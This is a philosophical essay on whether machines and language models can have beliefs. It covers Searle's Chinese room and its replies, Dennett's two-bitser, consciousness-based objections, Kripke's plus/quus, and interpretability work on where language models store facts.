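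In his commentary, *Searle on what only brains can do* (1980), Fodor agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs. But he accepted the robot reply, holding that a computer could have beliefs about the world if it had the right causal connections to it. Nobody yet knew what those connections were. A connection that runs through a man sitting in the robot's head might well be the wrong kind, but that would not show that every kind is wrong.

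Fodor may not have needed to give up even the connection that runs through the man. A telegraph clerk can pass on a message in a language he doesn't know, and the message still means what the sender meant. This shows that signals can be about something even when the person who passes them on doesn't know what. It doesn't show that the robot's records would have any meaning of their own, because the telegram gets its meaning from the sender.

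In 1991 Fodor changed his reply, saying that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, with no person in between, so Searle in the room isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of all the criticisms and said that Fodor had given no argument for it. Searle seems to be right. The man in the room follows the rules reliably and would have followed them correctly if the symbols had been different, which is what implementing a program ordinarily requires.

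Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, argued that people see bean sprouts and understand English, while their brains only make this possible. Searle imagines himself inside the robot doing the work of its brain, so she thought it was a category mistake to expect him to understand what the robot understands.

Boden made another reply based on the man's knowledge of English. According to Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply*, she used this "English reply" to locate intentionality in the room. The man has to understand the rule book to follow it. A computer doesn't read its program in that way, but the program's instructions make it carry out particular operations. Boden thinks this gives any program a "toehold in semantics", through what its instructions cause rather than what its words denote. The toehold is small, since an instruction to overwrite record 3 might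 in this sense be about record 3, but not about a bottle. For it to be about a bottle, Boden also needs the robot's connections to the table.

### Is a camera just another source of symbols?

Searle's answer to the robot reply treats the camera as a source of symbols. Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, argues that this leaves out what a sensor does. He gives the example of a thermostat, which a program can simulate by taking in a number that stands for the temperature, comparing it with another number and printing 1 for "turn on the furnace". A computer could do the comparison in a real thermostat, but the thermostat would still need a thermometer to measure the temperature and a furnace to heat the room.

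Searle also does only part of what the bottle robot does. When he looks up a row of digits, the camera has already turned light from the table into those digits, so he has taken over the computer's work but not the camera's. If he did the camera's work too, by looking at the table himself, he would see that bottle 3 was on its side. His argument depends on one person being able to run any program without understanding it, and there is no similar guarantee that a person can do the sensing without understanding what is sensed.

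Harnad distinguishes two kinds of functionalism. *Symbolic functionalism* holds that mental functions consist only of manipulating symbols, and Harnad thinks Searle has refuted it. *Robotic functionalism* holds that sensing, moving and other nonsymbolic processes are also part of having a mind, and Harnad thinks the Chinese room argument does not refute it. The word "bottle" is related to bottles only by convention, whereas the pattern a bottle produces on a camera's sensor depends on the bottle's shape through the laws of optics. Harnad thinks that permanently connecting a computer to particular sensors and motors fixes some of the interpretations that a programmer would otherwise choose.

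Searle could reply that the program still receives only digits from the camera. Harnad answers that the human brain also receives only a code from the retina. If receiving only a code made a robot purely syntactic, it would make people purely syntactic too. This seems to be a good reply to Searle, although a code isn't about a bottle just because a bottle caused it.

Harnad used to doubt that a machine could converse like a person without also drawing on sensory and motor abilities. Language models trained mostly on text have made that doubt harder to justify. But his argument about sensors doesn't depend on it, because the argument is about what a robot with a camera does that a program without one doesn't.

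The philosopher Georges Rey combines the robot reply with the systems reply. He describes a "modest mind" that perceives, draws deductive and inductive inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and representations of the world, and translates sentences into and out of those representations. He complains that Searle treats functionalists as if they cared only about inputs and outputs, when they also care how a system gets from one to the other. The extended bottle robot has simple versions of every ability Rey lists except language and inductive inference.

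Searle considers a still stronger combination, a robot that behaves just like a person and whose computer simulates every synapse of a human brain. He agrees that we would find it irresistible to ascribe intentional states to this robot. But he says that we would stop once we learned that a formal program explained its behaviour, and would think of it as an ingenious mechanical dummy. Some people surely would, but a functionalist could take the robot's inner workings as further evidence that it had beliefs because, unlike Block's lookup machine, it would have separate states that worked together as they do in a brain.

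### What brains have that programs lack

Searle thinks human beings have intentional states because of the biology of their brains. He compares thought with photosynthesis and lactation, which depend on particular chemical processes. He allows that Martians with brains made of different stuff might have beliefs, and in the 1990 article he leaves open whether silicon chips could produce thought. But he thinks anything that does produce thought must have causal powers equivalent to the brain's, just as an electric engine needs at least as much power as a petrol engine to drive a car as fast.

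Searle argues that a program can't guarantee the causal powers that produce understanding, because it can run on almost anything. His examples include water pipes, and old beer cans wired together and powered by windmills. Suppose a man operates a system of water pipes in which every connection corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He turns the taps in the right order and a Chinese answer comes out. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In his view, the pipes reproduce the pattern of the neurons' activity but leave out whatever it is about neurons that produces understanding.

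Searle adds that nobody mistakes other simulations for the real thing. A simulated rainstorm doesn't leave anyone wet. Some kinds of thirst arise when a substance called angiotensin II makes certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire. Searle says that a computer could simulate this process down to the last synapse without being thirsty, just as it could simulate digestion without digesting a pizza.

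For some activities, though, a good enough simulation is the real thing. A program that simulates an adding machine and gets the right totals has added the numbers. Harnad suggests that thinking may partly consist of computation, whereas flying doesn't, so a computer that simulates thinking might actually do part of it. Functionalists and Searle disagree about whether belief is more like digestion or addition, so the comparison with rainstorms can't settle the question. The bottle robot also does more than simulate, since its arm physically stands bottles up.

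Searle identifies the brain's special powers only by what they produce, so it is hard to test a machine for them or to know what an engineer should add to give the robot those powers. Harnad points out that a Boeing 707 and a DC-10 have different causal powers but can both fly, because many of the differences don't matter to flight. Functionalists propose that the brain's powers that matter to belief are those that let its states play the belief role. Searle rejects that proposal but offers no alternative.

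Suppose surgeons replaced your brain cells one by one with chips that had exactly the same inputs and outputs. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that, on Searle's view, you would probably go on talking as before but at some point stop meaning anything by what you said. Searle could reply that the chips might turn out to have the powers needed to produce meaning, but nothing you said or did would help anyone find out whether they did.

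### Syntax and the observer

In 1980 Searle argued that computers have syntax but no semantics. Ten years later, he argued that they don't have syntax either, except in relation to somebody who interprets them. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) explains the difference. Searle first claimed that a machine's physical states, including its symbols, don't determine what the symbols mean. He later questioned whether the machine really has any symbols.

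Searle compares computers with carburettors. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but nobody would say it could be made of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. But people say a computer could be made of pigeons, as long as somebody can treat their pecks as zeros and ones. Searle takes this to show that being a computer depends on how somebody interprets an object, whereas being a carburettor depends on what the object does.

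As Preston reconstructs the argument, computation is defined by syntax, and syntax depends on an observer, so computation does too. But what a person's thought is about doesn't depend on how an observer describes it. So computation can't be enough to give a thought its content.

Even if all this is right, it is not an objection to roles defined by physical causes and effects. In the bottle robot, a bottle on its side changes the charge in certain memory cells, and that charge makes the arm lift the bottle. This would happen even if nobody had called the charge a 1 or a symbol. By Searle's own test, the robot's record is therefore more like a carburettor than a computer made of pigeons. A functionalist can define the belief role by such effects without deciding whether the charge also counts as syntax.

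### Borrowed meaning and the two-bitser

People often say that an automatic door knows when to open. Searle says we talk this way because tools are extensions of our purposes, so we naturally extend our own intentionality to them. On his view, the squoggle on card 3 likewise has only derived intentionality, unlike people's thoughts, which have original intentionality.

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, introduces the distinction between original and derived intentionality with an encyclopedia. It contains information about thousands of things, but only because people made it for their use. Putting it into a computer that answers questions doesn't seem to change this. But drawing the distinction doesn't commit anyone to Searle's view of machines. Dennett counts Haugeland, who had already discussed the distinction, among his allies on this question, and Fodor, who had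 defended the robot reply, among his opponents. Fodor told him that Searle was right that simple artefacts, at least, have only derived intentionality.

Dennett's main example is the *two-bitser*, the part of an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. A real quarter normally puts it into a state Dennett calls Q. A metal slug of the right size and weight sometimes does too, and we then say the two-bitser has made a mistake. Suppose somebody moves it to Panama. Quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 also put it into Q, because American mints made them from the same stock as quarters. In Panama, accepting a quarter-balboa is correct and accepting an American quarter is a mistake, although nothing inside the two-bitser has changed.

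What the two-bitser's state means depends on what the device is for. If the owner of the Panamanian Pepsi franchise chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, the first one it accepts counts as a success. If it arrived in Panama by accident, its state means nothing there until somebody sees that it is useful and starts using it. Most of Dennett's opponents would accept this, since they think the two-bitser's states get their meaning from its makers and users. They disagree with him when he says the same about people.

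To extend the argument to people, Dennett imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen until 2401 in a capsule inside a giant robot that must protect you. Because you will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, foresee danger, form its own plans and bargain with other robots. It might start projects that last a century, or another robot might persuade it to abandon you. Dennett's opponents would have to say that the robot has only derived intentionality, because you built it to serve your purposes.

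But Richard Dawkins described animals, including people, as "survival machines" that natural selection built to preserve their genes. Dennett argues that if a robot built to protect a sleeper has derived intentionality, then so do we, because evolution built us to protect our genes. We can still have aims that don't serve our genes, just as the robot can have aims that differ from those of the person it protects.

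Dennett recognizes that it is odd to say our thoughts get their meaning from genes or natural selection, since genes don't think and natural selection has no plan in mind. The words on a shopping list get their meaning from somebody's thoughts, but natural selection has no thoughts. So we could accept that evolution explains human intentionality and still call it original, because it didn't come from the intentionality of anything else. Dennett seems here to confuse having a cause with getting meaning from something else's intentionality.

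This distinction helps Searle less than it might seem to, because if a process without thoughts can produce original intentionality in animals, perhaps training can produce it in a machine. Dretske told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality through learning, but couldn't have any when it was first made. Dennett thinks that if learning can produce it within a lifetime, natural selection can produce it over many generations, so an animal's inborn states should count too.

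Dennett also concludes, more radically, that there is sometimes no fact about what our thoughts mean. Suppose Jones travels to a planet where animals called schmorses look just like horses. When he sees one, he might wrongly think it is a horse or rightly think it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents say that one of these must be true, or else that Jones is too confused to think either. Dennett thinks there may be no more to discover than there was about the two-bitser on its first day in Panama. This doesn't follow just from the fact that we evolved. A theory of content might give a definite answer even if no one, including Jones, could tell what it was.

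### What is left of the argument

Searle is probably right that a program alone doesn't give a machine beliefs about bottles. The skittle machine is better support for this than the Chinese room, because the skittle machine runs the same program as the bottle machine but its records wouldn't be about bottles. This example doesn't depend on intuitions about a man in a room, and the systems reply doesn't affect it, because the two whole systems also run the same program.

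The bottle robot's full functional role includes the bottles, so the skittle machine doesn't show that this role is insufficient for meaning. Searle tried to cover this case by imagining himself inside the robot. He showed that a person could do the robot's computing without knowing what its records were about, but not that the records would be about nothing. He also gave no general reason why causal connections to bottles could never make the records about bottles. Anyone who thinks such connections could do so still has to explain which ones would.

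The Chinese room also tests for understanding a language, which takes more than having a belief. A dog may believe that there is food in its bowl without understanding any sentence that says so. In his reply to Dretske, Dennett makes a related distinction between a state's meaning for a creature and the creature's ability to recognise that meaning. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest without knowing that it is removing rivals for food. So Searle's report that he doesn't know what the squoggle means doesn't settle whether it has a meaning for the robot.

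Searle would say that this misses his objection that the computer's symbols mean nothing "as far as the computer is concerned". If he means that the computer can't say what its symbols stand for, a dog can't say what its states stand for either, and he thinks dogs have intentional states. If he means that the symbols don't affect how the machine handles the things they stand for, he is wrong about the bottle robot. He needs some further sense in which a state can mean something to its owner, and he later connected that sense with consciousness.

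## Whether beliefs require consciousness or answerability to reasons

Searle came to think that a state can mean something to its owner only if the owner is capable of consciousness. Other philosophers object that a causal role only describes what happens, whereas a belief can be right or wrong, and whoever holds it ought to accept what follows from it. Either objection, if sound, would apply to the bottle robot however good its camera and program were.

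### Could the record become conscious?

Most beliefs are unconscious most of the time. Someone who believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris still believes it when she is asleep. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, Searle (1990) therefore requires only that an unconscious intentional state be able, in principle, to become conscious. He calls this the *connection principle*. The sleeper's belief meets this requirement because she could wake up and think about the tower. But many linguists say that speakers unconsciously represent rules of grammar that introspection cannot reveal. Searle thinks that there are no such mental states, only processes in the brain. On his view, the robot's record is not a belief either, unless the robot can be conscious.

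Searle argues from the fact that people always think of a thing in some particular way, which he calls the *aspectual shape* of the thought. Someone may believe that Superman can fly without believing that Clark Kent can, although they are the same man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) reconstructs the argument as claiming that no unconscious physical or functional facts could determine how a person is thinking of something, and that only consciousness could. On this argument, an unconscious state therefore has an aspectual shape only if it is a disposition to have conscious states.

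The robot gives some reason to doubt this. Suppose its store lists the same bottle twice, as "bottle 3" and as "the birthday bottle", and nothing in the store connects the two. If a waiter types an instruction never to touch the birthday bottle, the arm will still lift bottle 3. The two entries have different effects because they pick out the bottle in different ways, and an engineer could discover this without asking whether the robot was conscious. Searle could reply that this isn't what he means by aspectual shape. But Robert Van Gulick complained that Searle's notion already has consciousness built into it. If so, the notion can't help show that intentionality needs consciousness.

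González-Castán (1999), in *The Connection Principle and the Classificatory Scheme of Reality*, finds a problem in Searle's account of the sleeper. According to Searle, her head contains only neurons while she sleeps, some of which could cause a conscious thought about the tower. It is then unclear why we should already call their state mental, since something that can cause a conscious thought need not itself be an unconscious thought.

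Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, doubt that any version of the principle is both plausible and in conflict with cognitive science. The principle may mean only that we can imagine any unconscious state being conscious. Linguists could accept that, since they needn't deny that somebody might invent a pill that let people introspect their own grammar. Or it may mean that each unconscious state could itself have been conscious, which may be false. When a word is on the tip of your tongue, your guesses tend to have the right first letter and number of syllables, so some unconscious state is already affecting them. Once you remember the word, that state's effects may be so different that it no longer counts as the same state.

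Fodor and Lepore set aside the claim that nothing could have intentional states if it could never be conscious. Psychologists can ignore this claim because they study creatures that are conscious at least some of the time, but it is the one that matters for a robot. Fodor and Lepore find it plausible but say Searle has not explained why it should be true. They say his only argument is that he can't think of anything else that distinguishes real intentionality from fake intentionality, which doesn't rule out some other difference.

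### Rabbits and rabbit parts

Defenders of *phenomenal intentionality* try to give the missing explanation. They say that some states are about things simply because of what it is like to be in them, and most add that all other intentionality depends at least partly on these states. Horgan and Tienson (2002) imagine a creature whose experience has always been exactly like yours, though it may be only a brain in a vat. When you see a picture hanging crooked, the creature has the same experience, and it may then have the experience of checking the picture with a level. They conclude that the creature believes there is a crooked picture in front of it, even if it has never been near a picture. If they are right, not all content depends on the connections to the world that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor tried to describe.

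That doesn't yet exclude the robot, because such connections might be another way for a state to get its content. The argument against the robot is that these connections leave the content too indefinite. In 1960 W. V. Quine pointed out that wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached rabbit parts, so a foreigner's use of a word may not show which of the two it means. Similarly, whenever bottle 3 is on its side, so are its undetached parts. The bottle and its parts reflect the same light into the camera, and the same arm movement lifts both.

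Horgan and Tienson think it plainly false that your own thoughts are indefinite in this way. They say that thinking that rabbits have tails is a different experience from thinking that collections of undetached rabbit parts have tail-subsets. With George Graham, they conclude that "content determinacy is fixed phenomenally" (quoted in Pautz, *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?*). Uriah Kriegel argues similarly.

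Two thoughts might feel different only because people think them in different words. Horgan and Tienson answer that the same words can go with different experiences. "Time flies" may be a remark about how quickly the day has gone or an order to time insects in a race. Kriegel imagines a string of words that reports a distant war in one language and tells a bedtime story in another. Critics reply that the mental images and emotions differ too, and may account for the whole difference. As a test, Robert Wilson thought that George Bush was president, and noticed images of one of Bush's speeches. He had the same thought again after doodling and wandering round the room, and noticed nothing distinctive. It is hard to see how to settle the disagreement when people look into their own minds and report different things.

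A functionalist might say that counting distinguishes bottles from their parts, since a robot that counts three bottles on the table would get a much higher number if it were counting parts. Quine would reply that we could reinterpret the robot's number words as well, so that any parts belonging to the same bottle count as one. But the functionalist can accept that some vagueness remains. A dog's belief that there is a rabbit in the hedge probably doesn't distinguish rabbits from undetached rabbit parts either, and the robot's record could be equally rough while still being about a bottle rather than a skittle. The argument from definite content also implies that consciousness is something over and above the physical facts, since on that argument the physical facts leave content open and consciousness settles it. Many philosophers would rather give up the claim that content is so definite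 than accept this.

Kriegel allows unconscious states to have derived content. On his view, such a state has whatever content an ideal interpreter would ascribe to it, where the interpreter is perfectly rational and knows all the facts about experience and the physical world. This interpreter might well decide that the robot's record represents bottle 3 as being on its side. But the interpreter would presumably decide this from what causes the record and what the record does, in which case the record's content would depend mostly on the robot's causal organisation.

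### Believing without feeling

A functionalist can also agree that experience is special but deny that this affects belief. In *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, Kim argues that beliefs and desires are reducible to the physical but that the felt qualities of experience are not. He thinks a causal role can define a belief but not how red looks. Two people might sort tomatoes the same way and use the same colour words even though red looked different to each of them. It is much harder to imagine mental states that function alike but differ in whether they are beliefs. As Fodor and Lepore remark, a doubt that functioned in every way like a conviction wouldn't be a doubt.

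Unconscious beliefs seem to support Kim's view. In one kind of case Christopher Peacocke discusses, a man says and consciously thinks that he isn't sexist, but behaves in plainly sexist ways. It is natural to say he has sexist beliefs, because they explain his behaviour better than his conscious thoughts can. Searle could reply that the man might come to recognise these beliefs, and that he is a conscious being anyway. So the example shows that a person's conscious thoughts can be a poor guide to his beliefs, but it doesn't show that something without any consciousness could have beliefs.

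Some defenders of phenomenal intentionality avoid such cases by denying that unconscious beliefs have content at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Galen Strawson thinks that to have a belief is only to be disposed to have contentful states. To deny on these grounds that the robot's memory is about a bottle, we would also have to deny that anything in the sleeper's head is about the Eiffel Tower, which is a lot to give up.

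The visiting aliens that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe are a better test, because we could be unsure whether they were conscious. The example works for belief as well as desire. Suppose the aliens steer round a storm, ask where they can land, and apologise when they find they have misread a map. We would explain all this by what they believed, and we wouldn't need a theory of consciousness first.

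This is good evidence that consciousness is not part of what we ordinarily mean by "belief", but it doesn't show that there can be belief without consciousness. Consciousness might turn out to be a hidden ingredient of belief, as hydrogen is of water. In that case, discovering that the aliens had beliefs would also show that they were conscious. But chemists established what water is made of by experiment, and nobody has yet found comparable evidence that consciousness is an ingredient of belief.

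Schwitzgebel takes a position in between, regarding belief as a cluster of dispositions to act, to think and to have certain experiences. Someone who believes that bottle 3 has fallen will tend to go and pick it up, to conclude that the carpet is wet, and to feel surprised if she finds the bottle standing. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini explain, Schwitzgebel counts a being with only some of the dispositions as a borderline believer. Such a being can be borderline even if we know all the facts about it, just as a man can be borderline bald even if we know exactly how much hair he has. Aliens who acted and reasoned as we do but felt nothing would be borderline cases. The bottle robot would be a much weaker case, because it also lacks most of the dispositions to think.

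Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini know of no argument from Schwitzgebel for including the experiences in the cluster. They doubt that adding them explains anything more, because dispositions to think already deal with the standard objections to defining belief by behaviour alone. They seem right that it is up to Schwitzgebel to argue for including them. Even if he is right, a machine without consciousness could still have beliefs, though its lack of consciousness would count against it.

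### Robby and the two planets

In *Machine Intentionality, the Moral Status of Machines, and the Composition Problem*, Anderson (2012) argues that without consciousness there may be no fact about what a machine believes. He imagines a robot in 2050, called Robby, that meets every functional condition for having beliefs but isn't conscious.

John has built a machine called Robby and sent it to a distant planet to mine C1, a rare medicinal chemical. Because the planet has electrical storms and a dense atmosphere, Robby has special sensors that work only there. When it finds a deposit, it might report that there are about 4 kilograms of C1 between 0.5 and 0.75 metres below the surface, and ask whether to extract it. After several years the market for C1 collapses. Conditions on a second planet happen to make the same sensors respond to C2, a valuable industrial solvent, so John moves Robby there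 to dig it up. But when Robby detects 40 pounds of C2 between 50 and 75 feet down, it still reports 4 kilograms of C1 just below the surface.

John corrects this with two cheap translation modules. One sits between Robby's language centre and its voice, and changes "C1" to "C2" and the quantities to match. The other sits behind the microphones and reverses those changes. Robby's central system still produces a sentence about wanting to extract C1 to provide the world with a medicine. Everyone else hears that Robby wants to extract C2 to provide a solvent, but when the microphones pick up that sentence, the second module changes it back to one about C1 before it reaches the central system.

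If the modules are part of Robby, then Robby finds C2, talks about C2 and seems to have true beliefs about it. If they are devices that John has attached to Robby, then Robby has false beliefs about C1, which the modules disguise. Anderson calls the question of whether the modules are part of Robby the *composition problem*. He argues that no functional fact settles it, so nothing settles what Robby believes. He adds that Kim would have to choose C2, because Kim wrote in 2007 that intentional states "supervene on behavior", meaning that they cannot differ unless behaviour differs.

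Anderson then tells a similar story about a person. He kidnaps a neighbour, Sally, and takes her to a planet where her malfunctioning senses make her think she is at home growing flowers. In fact she is mining C2 for him, and he has put two translation modules in her brain. It would be outrageous to say that Sally now wants to mine C2. If she discovered the truth after fifty years, she would scream that she had thought she was raising plants, and she would be right. Anderson thinks the content of her thoughts comes from whatever makes her an object of moral concern, which he takes to be her conscious states. Robby has none, so its words mean only whatever it suits John to have them mean. Anderson concludes that only beings with moral status can have beliefs, which includes dogs but excludes thermostats and Robby.

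A functionalist can reply that the modules only translate speech. If John took them out, Robby would dig in the same places because of the same stored goal of supplying a medicine. We can therefore ask what Robby's goal and records do without first deciding whether the modules are part of Robby. Anderson's objection may apply to Kim's remark about behaviour, but it does not apply to a theory that also includes inner causes. Consciousness does not remove problems about boundaries either, since Otto is conscious and philosophers still disagree about whether his notebook is part of his mind.

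Besides the difficulty with the modules, what Robby's sensors respond to has changed. On many theories, a word's reference shifts if its user stays long enough in new surroundings, so Robby's "C1" would at first refer to the medicine and eventually to the solvent. Anderson objects that nothing fixes how long this takes. He accepts that the name "Madagascar" changed its reference over time, but thinks our sense of how long such a change needs depends on human interests. That may be so, but a change can be real without happening at a definite moment, and on these theories "C1" clearly refers to the medicine on Robby's first day at least.

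A functionalist can also appeal to Sally's protest. If she learned the truth, she would stop digging and demand to go home, which is a fact about how her states would affect her behavior. If Robby would likewise stop and search for the medicine on learning that its cargo cured nobody, we would have a similar reason to say that it had wanted C1 all along. If it would carry on digging instead, perhaps its desire was never that definite.

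Moral status itself seems the wrong sort of thing to settle what a creature's thoughts are about. A creature whose only experience was an occasional headache would deserve some moral concern, but its headaches couldn't determine whether it was thinking about C1 or C2. A woman who saw and thought just as Sally does, but never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant, would surely still be thinking about flowers. Anderson, however, is undecided whether a conscious creature could lack all such feelings, and says that if one could, its consciousness might not be enough to settle what its thoughts were about. If consciousness fixes content, it must do so in the way Horgan and Tienson describe, and moral status adds nothing.

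Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also reject the assumption that only conscious beings have interests. They imagine a being that behaves just like a normal person but has no experience, then add a single unchanging experience of a white visual field. The added experience seems to make no difference to whether the being's life can go well or badly. On their view, a machine that had desires could have interests because of them, which reverses Anderson's order, in which desires depend on interests.

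Anderson ends by supposing that he is wrong and that Robby does have beliefs and desires. John must still choose between thwarting Robby's desire and leaving 25 relatives homeless. Anderson expects we would treat Robby more like a thermostat than a person. Kim likewise notes that we treat creatures that can feel pain and pleasure very differently from things that can't. This difference is a reason for John to put his family first, but not a reason to think that Robby lacks the desire.

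### Plus and quus

In 1982 Saul Kripke published an example that raises the question of what makes an answer a mistake. Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you say 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, an operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should have said 5. Every sum you had done before fits both interpretations.

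The fact that you were always disposed to say 125 doesn't settle what you meant by "plus". People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and we don't conclude that they mean some odd operation that makes their wrong answers right. What you mean by "plus" determines what you ought to say, which can differ from what your dispositions lead you to say.

Computers have a simple version of the problem. Suppose the robot keeps its count of lifted bottles in a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255. When it adds 100 to 200, it gets 44, because the count starts again from 0 after 255. It may have added wrongly, or it may have correctly performed a different operation that gives 44 for these numbers. An engineer could trace every signal in the chip and still not know which. The manual might specify the operation, but it records what the designers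 intended, so the standard of correctness would derive from their intentions, just as the meaning of a shopping list derives from the intentions of the person who wrote it.

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality also use Kripke's example, because they think consciousness makes it definite that you mean plus. Kripke had already considered whether a special feeling could do this. He asked how a distinctive headache, even if you had it every time you thought of the plus sign, would help you work out whether to answer 125 or 5. Defenders can reply that understanding addition is nothing like having a headache, but they still have to explain how an experience you have now can settle the answers to endless sums you have never considered.

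Lewis suggested that some interpretations are better than others because they are more natural. Quus contains an arbitrary exception, so we should prefer plus unless something counts against it. This helps with quus but less with the robot's counter, because mathematicians consider arithmetic that starts again at a fixed number, as on a clock face, perfectly natural.

Millikan can appeal to what the counter is for. If the robot learned to use its count to order new corks, and earned rewards when the order was right, then a count of 44 after 300 lifts is a failure, whatever anyone intended. Someone may object that if the count never passed 255 during training, both operations would have earned the same rewards. Millikan could answer that the robot earned them because the count matched the number of lifts, and that adding "up to 255" does not help explain its success. This answer seems plausible,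 but it provides only a standard for success and failure, and a heart that pumps badly can fail by such a standard without being unreasonable.

### Commitments and reasons

In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom treats believing and asserting as taking on commitments. A parrot could learn to squawk "red" at red things as reliably as any person, but a person who says that something is red is also committed to its being coloured and not green, and other people may ask for her reasons. The extended bottle robot makes some inferences of this kind, such as that an unstoppered bottle on its side is leaking. If a fault prevented that inference, the record would have one fewer effect, whereas a person who failed to draw the conclusion would still be committed to it, and a friend could tell her she ought to have seen it.

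Davidson set a different condition, that nobody can have beliefs without understanding that a belief may be false. If a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find the pocket empty, it is because he realises he was wrong. Davidson thought this understanding required language, and concluded that dogs have no beliefs. The robot overwrites a false record without recording that it was false. Davidson also held that we can ascribe beliefs to people only by finding them largely rational, and that standards of rationality have no counterpart in physics. He concluded that no strict laws connect beliefs with physical states.

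An engineer could give the robot some of the missing abilities. The robot could store the evidence for each record, show it to a waiter who asked, and withdraw the record when it learned that the long shape in the image was a shadow. It could also keep a list of its past mistakes and rely less on the camera in the late afternoon. Brandom could still say that this only describes what the robot does. But a neuroscientist could also describe a person's brain without mentioning commitments, and that wouldn't show that the person had none.

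Many functionalists would say that these norms apply to beliefs but do not make them beliefs. Sobel and Copp made a similar point about direction of fit when they said that a state should give way to evidence because it is a belief. On this view, calling a belief correct may mean only that it is true. The functionalist then still has the hard task of explaining how the robot's record can be false, but does not have to explain how the robot could be to blame for it.

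Dogs and babies are also a problem for Brandom and Davidson. A dog that barks up the wrong tree seems to be mistaken about where the cat is, though it can't give reasons or reflect on its error. Davidson accepted that dogs have no beliefs, but it seems more plausible that he and Brandom described an ability that only some believers have. If so, the robot's inability to defend its records would show that it doesn't reason as we do, but would leave open whether it has beliefs as simple as a dog's.

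Adam Pautz combines the two objections. He holds, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that "Consciousness grounds rationality", and that facts about what it is rational to think help determine what somebody believes. If it looks to you as though a bottle has fallen, that gives you a reason to believe that it has. The robot has no conscious experience of the bottle, so on this view it has no such reason. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that machines can form beliefs by methods as reliable as you like, and that these beliefs could be justified unless all justification comes from how things seem to somebody. They think there are powerful objections to that view. A robot with a clean lens appears to have better grounds for its records than one with a scratched lens, even if neither sees as people do.

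## Whether language models store beliefs and preferences in their weights

An engineer can look up what the bottle robot has on record about bottle 3, but nobody can look up a fact this way in a large language model. A model will generate the sentence "New Orleans is in Louisiana," but it contains no table of sentences in which an engineer could find that one.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain what a language model does with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers, which passes through a series of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier words to the list and passes it through a neural network. After the last layer, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a very low one.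 The lists are the model's *activations*, and they last only while it is processing a text. The *weights* are the numbers that determine how each layer changes the lists. Training gradually adjusts the weights to make the words that came next in the training text more probable. The weights normally stay fixed once people start using the model.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, matches a network's weights and activations to two kinds of belief. The weights would hold lasting but inactive beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. Activations would correspond to judgements a person is making at the moment.

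This shows roughly where to look for the belief about New Orleans, but not which weights make it up. A single fact may depend on many weights, and each weight may contribute to answers about other things. This is a difficulty for functionalists, because Block's lookup machine failed by lacking separate states that could act on one another.

Researchers can sometimes narrow down which parts of a model produce a particular answer. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues studied GPT-J, a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for the tower's name until the answer changed, then restored the original activations a few at a time to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from those just before the output, the activations that mattered most were in a middle layer. When researchers alter that layer so that the model answers "Rome", it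 also advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome. But it doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower's name. Someone who believed the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

### Only predicting the next word?

Some critics think language models have no beliefs or preferences to find. Emily Bender and colleagues called a language model a "stochastic parrot" that stitches words together without reference to meaning. Murray Shanahan, who studies AI and philosophy of mind, warned in 2022 against saying that a model believes things, because a bare model only predicts which words follow which. He accepts that a model contains knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but saying that Wikipedia "knew" Burundi was south of Rwanda is a figure of speech.

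Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with the means of achieving it. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text, even if nobody trained the model to do so. They compare this with evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants yet produced creatures that often form true beliefs. Suppose a story says that a waiter stood three bottles up and then knocked over the third. A model with some state that tracked which bottle was down would be better at predicting what the waiter picks up next.

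By the same reasoning, training also favours states that have nothing to do with truth. Much of what people write is fiction, error or propaganda, and to continue a flat-earther's blog, a model has to track what flat-earthers say. So the argument shows only that training could produce belief-like states. Levinstein and Herrmann accept this and conclude that whether language models have beliefs is largely an empirical question.

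Others go further. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models meet key conditions of the informational, causal, structural and teleological theories of representation. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) finds no decisive argument against ascribing mental states to these models. It treats our habit of ascribing them as a defeasible reason to accept undemanding states such as beliefs and desires, but urges more caution about consciousness.

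### Four conditions

If the question is empirical, researchers need criteria for identifying a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for an internal state to be belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

| Condition | What it requires | Related part of the belief role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model should know | Responding to how things are |
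| Coherence | It agrees across paraphrases, reverses under "not", and extends to sentences joined by "and" or "or" | Inference |
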